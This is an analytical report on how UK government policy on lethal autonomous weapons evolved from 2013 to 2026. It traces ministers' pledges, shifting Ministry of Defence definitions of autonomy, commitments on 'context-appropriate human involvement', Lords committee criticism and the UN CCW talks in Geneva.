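# UK government policy on lethal autonomous weapons ("killer robots") from 2013 to 2026

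## What ministers told Parliament in 2013

UK government policy on lethal autonomous weapons ("killer robots") rests on a few statements that ministers made to Parliament in 2013. They said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and they declined to back a ban. Later ministers kept both positions but changed much of the wording around them, which raises the question of whether the policy itself changed. The main events after 2013 began in 2015, when the government opposed a ban during talks in Geneva. In 2017–18 the Ministry of Defence published a definition that a House of Lords committee then criticised. The ministry set out a policy on artificial intelligence in 2022. Another Lords committee reported in December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024. The Geneva talks reached the end of their mandate in September and November 2026.

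Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS) for a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States still disagree about what the term covers, and British ministers usually speak of "fully autonomous weapons" instead. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. States carry out these Article 36 reviews themselves and need not publish the results. The British campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision.

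The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty under which states restrict particular weapons through separate protocols. States used it to ban blinding lasers before any army had deployed them. The CCW works by consensus, so one objecting state can hold up a decision. Its expert group on autonomous weapons held the last session of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That November, governments agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

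### The call for a pause

Pressure on governments had started to build in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard University published a report on lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's arms director told the broadcaster RFE/RL that it was the first major report on the issue. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London and demanded a treaty ban. Within days the UN posted online a report by its Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

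In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2013) used "lethal autonomous robotics" to mean robotic weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until states had agreed an international framework. He also asked states to commit themselves to IHL and human rights law in all work on robotic weapons, to be open about how they conduct weapons reviews, and to join an international debate.

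Heyns thought it foreseeable that the machines could comply with the law "under certain circumstances", especially alongside human soldiers. His deeper worries were that nobody might be held responsible for an unlawful death, and that letting a machine decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself. He also warned against relying on governments' declared intentions. States able to build these weapons said they did not currently envisage using them, but Heyns observed that armies had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that "initial intentions are often cast aside" once a technology offers an advantage.

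### The answers of March 2013

Ministers had stated the core of the British position before either the campaign or the UN report became public. The MP Martin Caton wanted an international ban on weapons that set and engage targets without further human intervention. In early March, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt replied to his written question that existing IHL was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons" and that the government had no plans to call for a ban. On 7 March Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, wrote that his ministry funded no research into fully autonomous weapons. He added that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without a human in the command decision-making process. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), an early critique of the policy, quotes both answers.

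On 26 March, Lord Harris of Haringey asked Astor in the Lords about the deployment of autonomous weapons (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). Astor replied that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons, and that such systems did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all". He said the Ministry of Defence "currently has no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". A few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, he added, but naval personnel would always set the parameters.

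Lord West of Spithead found this confusing. He saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether the UK had stopped developing them. In reply, Astor distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones. He said an automatic system reacts to a limited number of stimuli in the same way each time, as a car's automatic transmission changes gear at a certain speed. A fully autonomous system uses some artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions in a very complex environment, and its behaviour may not be predictable in detail. He then said that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control", an assurance that MPs and campaigners went on quoting.

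Philip Dunne, another defence minister, had already used similar wording when he told MPs that the government had no intention of developing systems without human intervention "in the weapon command and control chain". The passage is in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Anas Sarwar and Philip Dunne* and seems to come from a debate on drones in December 2012.

### The Commons debate of 17 June

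Nia Griffith, the Labour MP for Llanelli, raised the UN report in the Commons in an adjournment debate, a short debate at the end of the day's business in which a minister replies to a backbencher. Hansard (2013) has the full text. Griffith had sent Burt her speech that afternoon and he had gone through it with officials, so his comments on her wording were considered.

She said that many states in Geneva had pledged support for a moratorium and that the UK alone had opposed one. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) includes a transcript of the Human Rights Council session of 30 May, which only partly supports her claim. The British delegate did not mention a moratorium. He said that existing law was sufficient and that the UK had no plans "to call for or to support an international ban". Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, therefore described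 the UK as the only state to openly oppose a ban. Sierra Leone and Cuba fully backed the moratorium. Pakistan wanted a ban, and its delegate also said on behalf of the 56-member Organization of the Islamic Conference that states should establish moratoriums. China wanted further study, while Germany, Russia and Brazil welcomed or praised the UN report without endorsing a moratorium.

Burt confirmed the refusal without pointing out that his diplomat had never mentioned a moratorium. The UK had "no plans at present to develop lethal autonomous robotics", he said, "but we do not intend to formalise that in a national moratorium". He disputed only the level of support for a pause, saying that it was far weaker than Griffith suggested and that French and American attitudes were very similar to Britain's. He had a fair case on the numbers, at least if one counts national speeches and leaves out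 the Islamic bloc. His comparison with France and the United States was weaker. Both countries, like Burt, wanted the discussion moved to a forum with expertise in the law of war, and France said that it did not intend to acquire weapons able to fire independently. But neither country spoke against a ban, and a 2012 Pentagon directive barred such weapons unless they passed set procedures. Heyns called the directive "a form of moratorium".

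Burt's reply contained four commitments:

1. The UK does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has "no intention of developing them".
2. The operation of its weapons "will always be under human control".
3. Existing international law is sufficient, so the UK needs no moratorium.
4. The UK must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", in accordance with international law.

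The commitment not to develop such weapons depends on how they are defined. Griffith defined them as weapons which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, and Burt told her that this "was correct". Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, asked how that differed from a naval weapon already in service that works entirely by itself once someone has set the parameters. Burt answered that setting the parameters was the human element, and that a ship's defences against incoming missiles were therefore automatic. Heyns drew a similar line between automatic and autonomous machines. But the American delegate in Geneva had said that some existing weapons, including the Aegis and Patriot air defences, did meet the rapporteur's basic definition. Britain therefore disagreed with an ally that was applying the same definition to much the same kind of equipment when it said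 that no autonomous weapons existed.

Griffith also asked how much human control was enough. Burt said the armed forces would confirm that every target was a lawful military one. He said they would select and attack targets under "an appropriate level of command authority and control", but did not say what level was appropriate.

On the law, Burt went further than any previous British minister. Although he refused a moratorium, he was more pessimistic about the weapons than the rapporteur who was asking for one. Griffith had written that robots "may never be able" to meet the requirements of IHL. "She is absolutely correct; they will not," Burt said, and he gave this as the reason the UK was not developing them and why existing law should prevent others from doing so. When Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat, asked about British companies building such weapons for export, he gave the same answer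 and added that they would not meet the export criteria.

He met some of the rapporteur's other requests. He promised to place the government's policy on Article 36 reviews in the House of Commons Library, and he agreed that the CCW was the right place for an international debate.

### No intention, and a reserved right

Burt's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons is in tension with the right he reserved to develop technology "as it evolves". The two are compatible if fully autonomous weapons will never comply with international law, because he reserved the right only within that law. On this reading, he kept the right to develop better sensors, drones and automatic defences, but not fully autonomous weapons.

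That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech. Burt said that British policy was in some areas "more restrictive than the legal freedoms allowed", and he said much the same when explaining his answer on the moratorium. A policy against fully autonomous weapons can only be stricter than the law if the law permits at least some of them. He also said that nobody could know how the technology would develop, and that it would be wrong to deny the armed forces "legitimate and effective capabilities". The Ministry of Defence had taken the permissive view of the law in 2011, in a doctrine note that Article 36 quoted. The ministry wrote that an unmanned aircraft could fire based on data from its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

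Campaigners quickly noticed the problem. The United Nations Association (UNA-UK) compared "no plans at present" with "will not" in *Parliamentary debate* and found them inconsistent. Article 36 asked whether ministers thought that existing law prevented these weapons or only regulated them, since Burt had said both. The group wrote that his statements were coherent if "regulate" meant "prohibit". It also complained that his only reason against a moratorium was a guess about other countries' support. That is a little unfair, because his closing remarks about the needs of the armed forces gave another reason, though it counts equally against the first of his commitments.

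In a letter sent afterwards, Burt stressed that the UK did not intend to close off the option of developing such technologies in the future, according to Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*. The 2013 policy is therefore best understood as an abstention that ministers could reverse, since "will not" was a judgement about the machines anyone could then foresee.

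The dispute over a moratorium was about who could end the UK's restraint. Under a moratorium on Heyns's terms, the UK would have waited for an international framework, whereas under Burt's policy a minister could change course whenever the government saw fit. A moratorium would not have stopped any British programme, since the government said it had none, and Heyns's minimum list did not include development, which Burt's promise covered.

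### Telling substance from wording

Ministers have rephrased these commitments many times. In this report, a change counts as substantive if one statement rules out a weapon, a use or a diplomatic step that another allows, whether the change loosens or tightens the policy. Any other change is one of wording. "No intention" and "no plans" count as ruling something out for as long as ministers stand by them.

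UK policy on autonomous weapons changed only slightly during 2013, though ministers' wording varied. Astor said in March that his ministry "currently" had no intention of developing such systems. Burt left out that word in June but said "at present" in the same speech, so the meaning was unchanged. The position on a ban did change slightly. In March Burt had no plans to *call for* one, which left the UK free to join a ban that others proposed, but by the end of May the UK had no plans to *support* one either. In June he also ruled out a national moratorium. His remark that the law should prevent fully autonomous weapons would have been the largest change of the year, and Article 36 welcomed it as a "significantly stronger barrier" than the position in Geneva. However, he continued to say that the law regulated these weapons, and he kept the option of building them, so no permitted weapon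 became prohibited.

In December 2016 Earl Howe, then a defence minister, told Parliament that the government "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them" (UK Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2016), repeating Burt's sentence almost word for word. Whether it was the same promise depends on what "fully autonomous" meant, and Burt and Astor had already given the phrase different meanings in 2013. For example, a drone that patrols an area and fires at anything matching a fixed radar signature fits the definition that Burt accepted from Griffith, because it selects its own targets after launch. Astor would have called the same drone automatic, because it reacts to one stimulus in the same way every time.

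## How the government defined an autonomous weapon

Whether the UK has promised not to build that drone depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If the term covers any weapon that picks its own targets after launch, ministers have given up a kind of weapon that other armed forces already use. But if it covers only machines that understand what a commander wants, the promise rules out only something that ministers say does not exist. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the Ministry of Defence's doctrine for drone operations, said its definitions were important because they were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to the ministry's reading of international law.

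### The doctrine note of 2011

The official definition predates Burt's pledge and comes from Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which the ministry issued on 30 March 2011. The note divided machines into automated and autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors and is "programmed to logically follow a pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can "take appropriate action to bring about a desired state", based on that understanding and its view of its surroundings. It chooses between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". Its overall activity will be predictable, but individual actions may not be.

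The note then made the definition stricter. It said autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need to understand a situation as well as a human does. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard. The note predicted that companies would sell increasingly complex machines as autonomous, but said the ministry should treat a machine as automated, however complex, if it could be shown to follow rules and lack human-level understanding.

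The note was meant to stimulate debate, and its preface warned that it did not describe "a position of consensus". It did not always keep to its own definition. It said that "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now" where targets were easy to tell apart and little else was around, and cited data from the Brimstone and ALARM missiles, although neither missile meets the definition's requirement to understand intent.

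The note also contained a version of the ministers' promise that did not use the word "autonomous". It said the ministry had "no intention to develop systems that operate without human intervention" in the weapons command and control chain. Dunne and Astor repeated that wording almost exactly. It covered any system that operated without human intervention, however simple or sophisticated the machine was. In June 2013 Burt applied "no intention" to "fully autonomous weapons" instead. From then on the promise covered only weapons that counted as "fully autonomous", and the ministry had already published a very narrow definition of "autonomous".

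### The doctrine of 2017

In August 2017 the ministry replaced the note with Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the doctrine on unmanned aircraft. The new publication kept both definitions almost word for word and repeated the pledge. It also tied the pledge to the ministry's own definition, describing fully autonomous weapons as machines "with the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide what to do without relying on people. The ministry had now set aside the definition that Burt had accepted from Griffith, which did not mention understanding.

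The Ministry of Defence's main reason for separating automated from autonomous systems was responsibility for attacks. The law may hold the government, the chain of command or the person who gave the last order responsible, but this works only if the weapon keeps behaving predictably after the order. An autonomous system may not, because it interprets its orders rather than following known rules as an automated system does.

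The ministry's clearest example of a weapon that was automated rather than autonomous was Phalanx, an automatic gun that dates from the 1980s, along with its offshoot C-RAM. In automatic mode, these guns shoot down incoming fire that arrives too fast for any person to react, but a person always sets the limits within which they work. The ministry saw no reason to class them with machines that think, and it complained that manufacturers used "autonomous" for anything they liked. The UK believed it needed "increasing automation, not autonomy", and the ministry doubted that commanders or politicians would ever want a weapon that limited their own decisions.

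The argument about responsibility is a good reason to require predictable weapons, but a weapon can be unpredictable without understanding anything. The ministry conceded in both publications that predictability was likely to fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. A missile that follows a simple rule may still hit something its designers never thought of. Some weapons would also fit neither definition. Software trained to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures follows no set of rules that a commander could know and does not understand a commander's intent, so a weapon that relied on it would be neither automated nor autonomous.

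### The dispute of 2018

The ministry had admitted in 2017 that other countries often defined the terms very differently. Article 36 welcomed this admission in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* as a step towards recognising that definitions were a matter for international negotiation. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more critical in *AI in the UK*, published on 16 April 2018. The committee was studying AI in general, and acknowledged that it had not examined weapons as thoroughly as a full inquiry would.

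Its witnesses disagreed about what counted as autonomous. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone "capable of loitering over an area and deciding which target to go for", which had already seen combat. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, objected that the Harpy was a fairly simple computer system. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, took a view close to the ministry's. She would not call a weapon "genuinely autonomous" if it had instructions to look for certain features, because it was following a predictable program.

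However, Sharkey told the peers that the ministry's test set the bar so high that it was effectively meaningless. He also said that arms manufacturers played up their products' autonomy in marketing but played it down in front of the UN, and pointed out that BAE Systems had called its Taranis drone autonomous.

The committee compared the British definition with those of seven other states and the Holy See, and found that none required a machine to be as capable to count as autonomous. The others were all based on how far people supervised the weapon or chose its targets. Only the British definition required the machine to understand intent, which the peers thought might imply "at least some level of sentience". They concluded that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. In their view, it limited the UK's part in international debate, made an agreed definition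 harder to reach, and could let the country move towards increasingly autonomous weapons without having thought about it.

They recommended that the UK adopt a definition "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world", and that the government convene a panel of military and AI experts to write it within eight months, by mid-December 2018.

The committee was right that Britain's definition differed from those of other countries, but those countries had no single definition that Britain could copy. The American definition covered any weapon that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the Dutch definition was similar. Both would have included the Harpy. But France counted only weapons with no link to the military chain of command, and Italy counted only those that learned for themselves and were entirely beyond human control. Under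 either the French or the Italian approach, Britain could still have excluded almost every weapon that an army would want.

In *Lords AI committee*, the campaign group Article 36 objected more bluntly, placing the British definition "in the realm of science fiction". It warned that the UK might acquire weapons that fell outside the definition but still chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the group argued that the pledge could look progressive "without actually applying any constraint" on increasingly autonomous weapons.

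This is mostly fair. The ministry wrote that such machines might never exist, so promising not to build them required it to give up nothing at the time. But the 2011 note had reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence, which it distinguished from clever automation, was between five and fifteen years away. By that estimate, the pledge might have ruled out weapons that could actually be built by 2026. Ministers had also promised to keep every weapon under human control, whatever it was called, and in 2018 any practical limit on British weapons had to come from that promise.

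In June 2018 the government replied that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system" because the UN's expert group was still discussing the matter and had not agreed on a definition. The government did not mention the panel or the deadline. The ministry gave the same reason when a later parliamentary question asked what representations it had received about the definition. Waiting for an international agreement did not address the committee's complaint that the British definition was obstructing one. The ministry had also written its own definition in 2011 without an international agreement.

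The ministry was a little more flexible than the reply suggested. *Human-Machine Teaming*, its concept note from the same year, kept the definition but added an annex on the different ways people use the word "autonomous". The annex said that even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous in a technical setting, but that in ethics and law the word implied agency, which no machine would have in the foreseeable future. For other purposes, it was more useful to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, judged task by task. Article 36 called this a "subtle but significant response" to pressure from Parliament. The group wanted officials to spell out what human control they required rather than hurry to write a new definition.

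### The definition the government refused

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and its withdrawal notice refers readers to a general publication on air power. By December 2023 another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, had complained that the UK had no operational definition. Watts, a witness to the committee, had urged in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that any new definition leave out "higher level intent" because this requirement set a very high and perhaps unattainable standard and differed from what many other states used.

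The committee proposed two definitions. "Fully" autonomous systems were those that, once activated, could "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. "Partially" autonomous systems had "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying or engaging a target. The first definition was similar to the American one and to the one Burt had accepted in 2013.

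In evidence published by Parliament, one witness had advised against rushing to define autonomous weapons. The witness argued that most definitions in circulation would include radar-homing missiles that had been in use since the 1980s.

The government rejected both definitions in February 2024. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it declined to adopt "an official or operative definition" for the time being, for reasons it had not given in 2018. It said that many people in the debate wanted any official definition to be the starting point for a treaty banning some of the weapons. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine, and argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while ignoring the rules. It also objected that the proposed wording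 depended on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon that never acted autonomously in practice.

The last objection has some force, because a gun with an automatic mode *can* engage targets unaided even if its crew never switches that mode on. The fear of a ban is a less convincing reason to have no definition. The government accepted that the committee did not intend a ban, and the United States had used similar wording for years without accepting one. The government did not mention that if it had adopted the committee's wording and kept its own pledge, it would have found it hard to explain how a country with Phalanx in service possessed no fully autonomous weapons.

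### A new meaning in 2024

In the same year the government told the UN what it meant by the term after all, in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a four-page submission mostly about existing law. The government repeated its 2013 pledge, but now defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operated "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". It added that no state should develop or deploy them.

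The definition was now based on what people did around the machine rather than on the machine's intelligence. The government also changed how it talked about autonomy. In 2017 the ministry wanted automation rather than autonomy. By 2024 the UK Government agreed that its personnel would need proper training before operating autonomous weapon systems, and it told the UN that autonomy in weapons "can and must be used lawfully and ethically". It still ruled out *fully* autonomous weapons, but only those.

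The second half of the definition adds little. The UK Government wrote in the same submission that human responsibility for using a weapon "cannot be removed", however autonomous the weapon is, so legally no weapon could operate outside it. The pledge therefore depends almost entirely on the words "context appropriate". The government said that how much human involvement is needed would vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the threat.

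### The characterisation of 2026

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed the international wording that ministers had been waiting for since 2018. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told another CCW meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus that day, so the UK accepted it too. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries involved at 128.

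The group had provisionally agreed most of a characterisation the previous December, in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while carrying out those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, although Burt had told Flynn in 2013 that such a weapon would not count.

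States altered the December draft before they adopted it, so conclusions drawn from its wording are provisional. Accepting a characterisation in Geneva also does not oblige ministers to use it in the UK. The draft's opening words, still in square brackets, limited it to the purposes of the text under negotiation. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, asked in its subtitle whether the characterisation was "Consensus Without Agreement".

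### Three weapons compared

Three examples show how much the wording of the definition matters. The first is a ship's missile-defence gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself once a sailor has set its limits and switched it to automatic mode. The second is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its operator chooses the area and the type of target, and the drone picks the individual target. The third is a machine that understands a commander's intent. If it is told to keep the enemy from crossing a river, it works out how to do so and whom to attack, while an officer watches and can call it off.

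The table shows which weapons the government's pledge ("no intention of developing them") would rule out under each definition of "fully autonomous". The government rejected the 2023 wording and has not applied the 2026 wording to its pledge, so those two rows are hypothetical.

| Meaning of "fully autonomous" | Missile-defence gun | Loitering munition | Machine that grasps intent |
|---|---|---|---|
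| 2013: Burt's answers | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| 2017: ministry's doctrine | Allowed | Allowed if it follows set rules | Forbidden |
| 2023: Lords committee's proposal | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2024: submission to the UN | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2026: GGE wording, as drafted in December 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The government has never defined autonomous weapons in a way that would forbid the gun. In February 2024 it cited high-speed air defence as an example of a weapon that might need more autonomy than others. The committee's wording would have covered the gun, which fires at missiles, unless "lethal force" means only force against people.

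The loitering munition is the hardest case to classify, and the most practical one, because such weapons exist. It fits the definition that Burt accepted from Griffith, but Burt's argument about parameters would exclude it as easily as it excluded the gun. Under the 2017 doctrine it was automated, unless it recognised its targets by a learned method that neither definition covered. In 2024 its classification came to depend on whether choosing an area and a type of target is enough human involvement, which the submission leaves unclear.

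The definition changed in substance between 2017 and 2024, since each meaning forbids a weapon that the other could allow. Under the 2017 doctrine, a machine that could grasp intent was autonomous even with an officer watching, because the definition allowed for human oversight that "may still be present". Under the 2024 meaning, that officer's oversight might be all the human involvement the context requires, and the UK could then build the machine without breaking its commitment. The 2024 meaning is stricter about simple weapons. A loitering munition released with no limit on where or when it may attack counted as automated in 2017, and so was permitted, but the human involvement would be hard to call appropriate under the 2024 meaning.

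## How much human control the government promised

Under most official definitions, the pledge not to build fully autonomous weapons did not restrict existing weapons. The other promise of 2013, that people would always control whatever weapons Britain did build, therefore mattered a good deal. Burt had not said how much control he meant. Lord Astor gave more detail in the mid-2010s, when he answered a written question from Lord West to the Ministry of Defence.

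Astor wrote that in UK operations a human assessed every target and "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". People also found the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, which still needed a person to authorise the release. Astor called meaningful human control, the standard that campaigners wanted, "an emergent concept" that the UK was still working to define. Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* has the full text.

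Taken literally, Astor's answer rules out a drone that picks its own target after launch, because nobody would have assessed that target. But he was describing what the forces did at the time and made no promise about later weapons. He must also have used "authorised" loosely, because the crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode can only authorise its shots in advance.

### Control over a weapon's whole life

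British officials developed this idea of control in advance in two papers for the expert group in Geneva. They submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints* in August 2018. Its subtitle, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), described it as a British view of control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". *The human role in autonomous warfare* followed in 2020. The UK Government later cited both papers for what it called a lifecycle approach. Under this approach, people control a weapon whenever a qualified person makes a decision that directs or limits its behaviour, and many of those people work far from the battlefield.

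Control needs to extend beyond the operator because an operator with two seconds to decide will probably not notice if engineers have trained a weapon badly to recognise tanks. Campaigners accepted that control should run through a weapon's whole life, but worried that the British approach put too much of it in the early stages. In Article 36's *Letter to the UK government*, sent in November 2020, they asked for duties to control where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. They also pointed out that officials had said the 2020 paper "should not be read as a formal representation of UK policy".

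British diplomats had already said much of what the campaigners wanted to hear. Moyes (2020) reviewed the UK's contributions in Geneva for *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, a paper for Article 36, the group he helped to found. The diplomats had said that people could exert control by limiting a weapon's target profiles (the patterns that trigger an attack), when and where it runs, and how many times it may use force. Moyes thought this content very positive, but he complained that the diplomats always presented it within arguments against new law.

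The campaigners also asked in their letter about a statement by General Sir Nick Carter, the Chief of the Defence Staff, who had told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. They thought this conflicted with official policy, though a military robot need not carry a weapon or choose its own targets. The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied on 4 January that there had been "no change in UK policy". It said that British weapons would always be under human control and that "no UK weapons systems will be capable of attacking targets without this".

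### The Lords debate of November 2021

Ten months later, the defence minister Baroness Goldie did not repeat that promise to Parliament, despite several chances. The exchange, on 1 November 2021, began with a question about a treaty. Lord West said that engineers were already making hand-sized drones that could recognise a person's face and kill them. He asked whether the government agreed that a human, not a robot, should make the decision in any chain of events that ended in a death. Goldie answered that all weapons must comply with international humanitarian law. Parallel Parliament (2021) has the full exchange, and UNA-UK's *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons* identifies most of the speakers.

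Lord Lancaster then asked Goldie to confirm that the UK had agreed not to develop autonomous weapons, and to say where in the chain a human would intervene. She replied that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". Lord Coaker, for Labour, asked for an unequivocal statement that there would always be human oversight of lethal decisions, and Goldie told him that nobody could transfer accountability to a machine. When Baroness Smith, for the Liberal Democrats, said she was still not sure whether every decision to kill would involve a person, Goldie repeated her answer to Lancaster.

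Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* took this as a refusal to rule them out, and so did UNA-UK. UNA-UK noted that "do not use" was less reassuring than the older "no intention of developing" because it covered only the present. It also thought ministers might decide that killing without any human involvement was appropriate in some contexts.

Goldie called the subject "an area of evolving policy". She may simply have been avoiding commitments before the ministry published its AI strategy, which was already late. Her caution still shows that something was under review, because the sentence officials had written in January would have largely satisfied West, Coaker and Smith.

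### The policy of June 2022

In the Defence AI Strategy, published in June 2022, the Ministry of Defence invited readers to imagine energy weapons protecting ships with "lightning-fast target detection algorithms". It set out the rules for such weapons in a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and in that policy's annex on lethal autonomous weapons.

The annex restored a pledge that UNA-UK had found missing: the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The ministry called "weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. It also opposed making or using any system without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout its life, and said that such weapons could not satisfy the basic principles of the law of war.

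The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, or weapons that select and attack targets. Human involvement in those weapons could mean "some form of real-time human supervision" or control through setting the weapon's operational parameters. The ministry said it could exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always having real-time supervision, and that insisting on supervision might be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". It gave the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a human could react.

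In its 2022 policy, the ministry replaced two earlier promises with the rule about context-appropriate human involvement. Astor had pledged in March 2013 that no planned offensive system would be able to attack without a human in the command decision-making process, and officials had sent campaigners a broader version of that pledge in January 2021. Unlike Astor's pledge, the new rule covers defensive weapons as well as offensive ones. But the earlier promises were about what the weapons would be able to do, which an outsider could in principle check by examining them. The 2022 rule is about what people do around the weapon, and the ministry decides case by case how much they must do.

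This was looser than the practice Astor had described, in which a human assessed every target. A drone that finds its own target inside an area chosen by its operator did not fit that practice, but it might fit the 2022 policy, because choosing the area is a way of setting parameters.

Under the ministry's ethical principles for AI, "the ability to exercise human judgement" over a system's outcomes is essential, although the level of control may vary. Nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of responsibility, and the officer accountable for it must be satisfied that the control matches the risk. These are serious administrative requirements, but the people who must meet them also decide how much control is enough.

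In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, UK members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the admission that some line existed and the ministry's decision to drop the old test of understanding intent. But they wrote that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". They regretted that the ministry had not mentioned limits on time and area or the need to understand target profiles. The ministry had also not said whether a machine might fire automatically at people.

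A finding by Moyes two years earlier strengthens their complaint. British diplomats had named time, place and target profiles as means of control. The ministry could have used these to set a more exact standard, but it left them out. Moyes also sat on the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, but according to the policy, the panel had no part in making the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

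In September 2022 a written parliamentary question asked whether the ministry planned to elaborate on the phrase so that officers would know which weapons and practices were acceptable. The next year an MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under "direct human control". According to Forces News, Cartlidge repeated the government's two standard lines, that there would be context-appropriate human involvement and that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but he did not use the word "direct".

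### Proceed with Caution

The House of Lords set up its Committee on AI in Weapon Systems in January 2023 at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords AI committee of 2018. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group described the committee's members as coming from the core of the political and military establishment. The chairman, Lord Lisvane, had been clerk of the Commons defence committee in the 1980s.

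Some witnesses disliked the government's phrase, "context-appropriate involvement", but one told the peers, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that it might gain some support and that it would help to work out what it meant.

Cartlidge gave evidence on 7 September 2023 alongside a general and Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior official (AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Cartlidge said that the ministry would rather accept a platform that met about 70 per cent of its needs and improve it in service than wait for a perfect one. Lincoln said that a new process had halved the average time to sign a software contract, to 120 days. He also conceded that AI specialists might earn half of what they could in the private sector, or less. This evidence on buying equipment matters for human control because, if people are to exercise much of their control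 during design and testing, the ministry needs staff good enough to find the faults and needs to test again whenever the software changes.

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. According to UK Parliament's own summary, *Aspiration vs reality*, the peers agreed in principle with the aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". The ministry had said transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". The committee wanted the ethics panel to publish its minutes and consider autonomous weapons. It also thought low pay was making it harder to recruit people who could scrutinise what companies offered.

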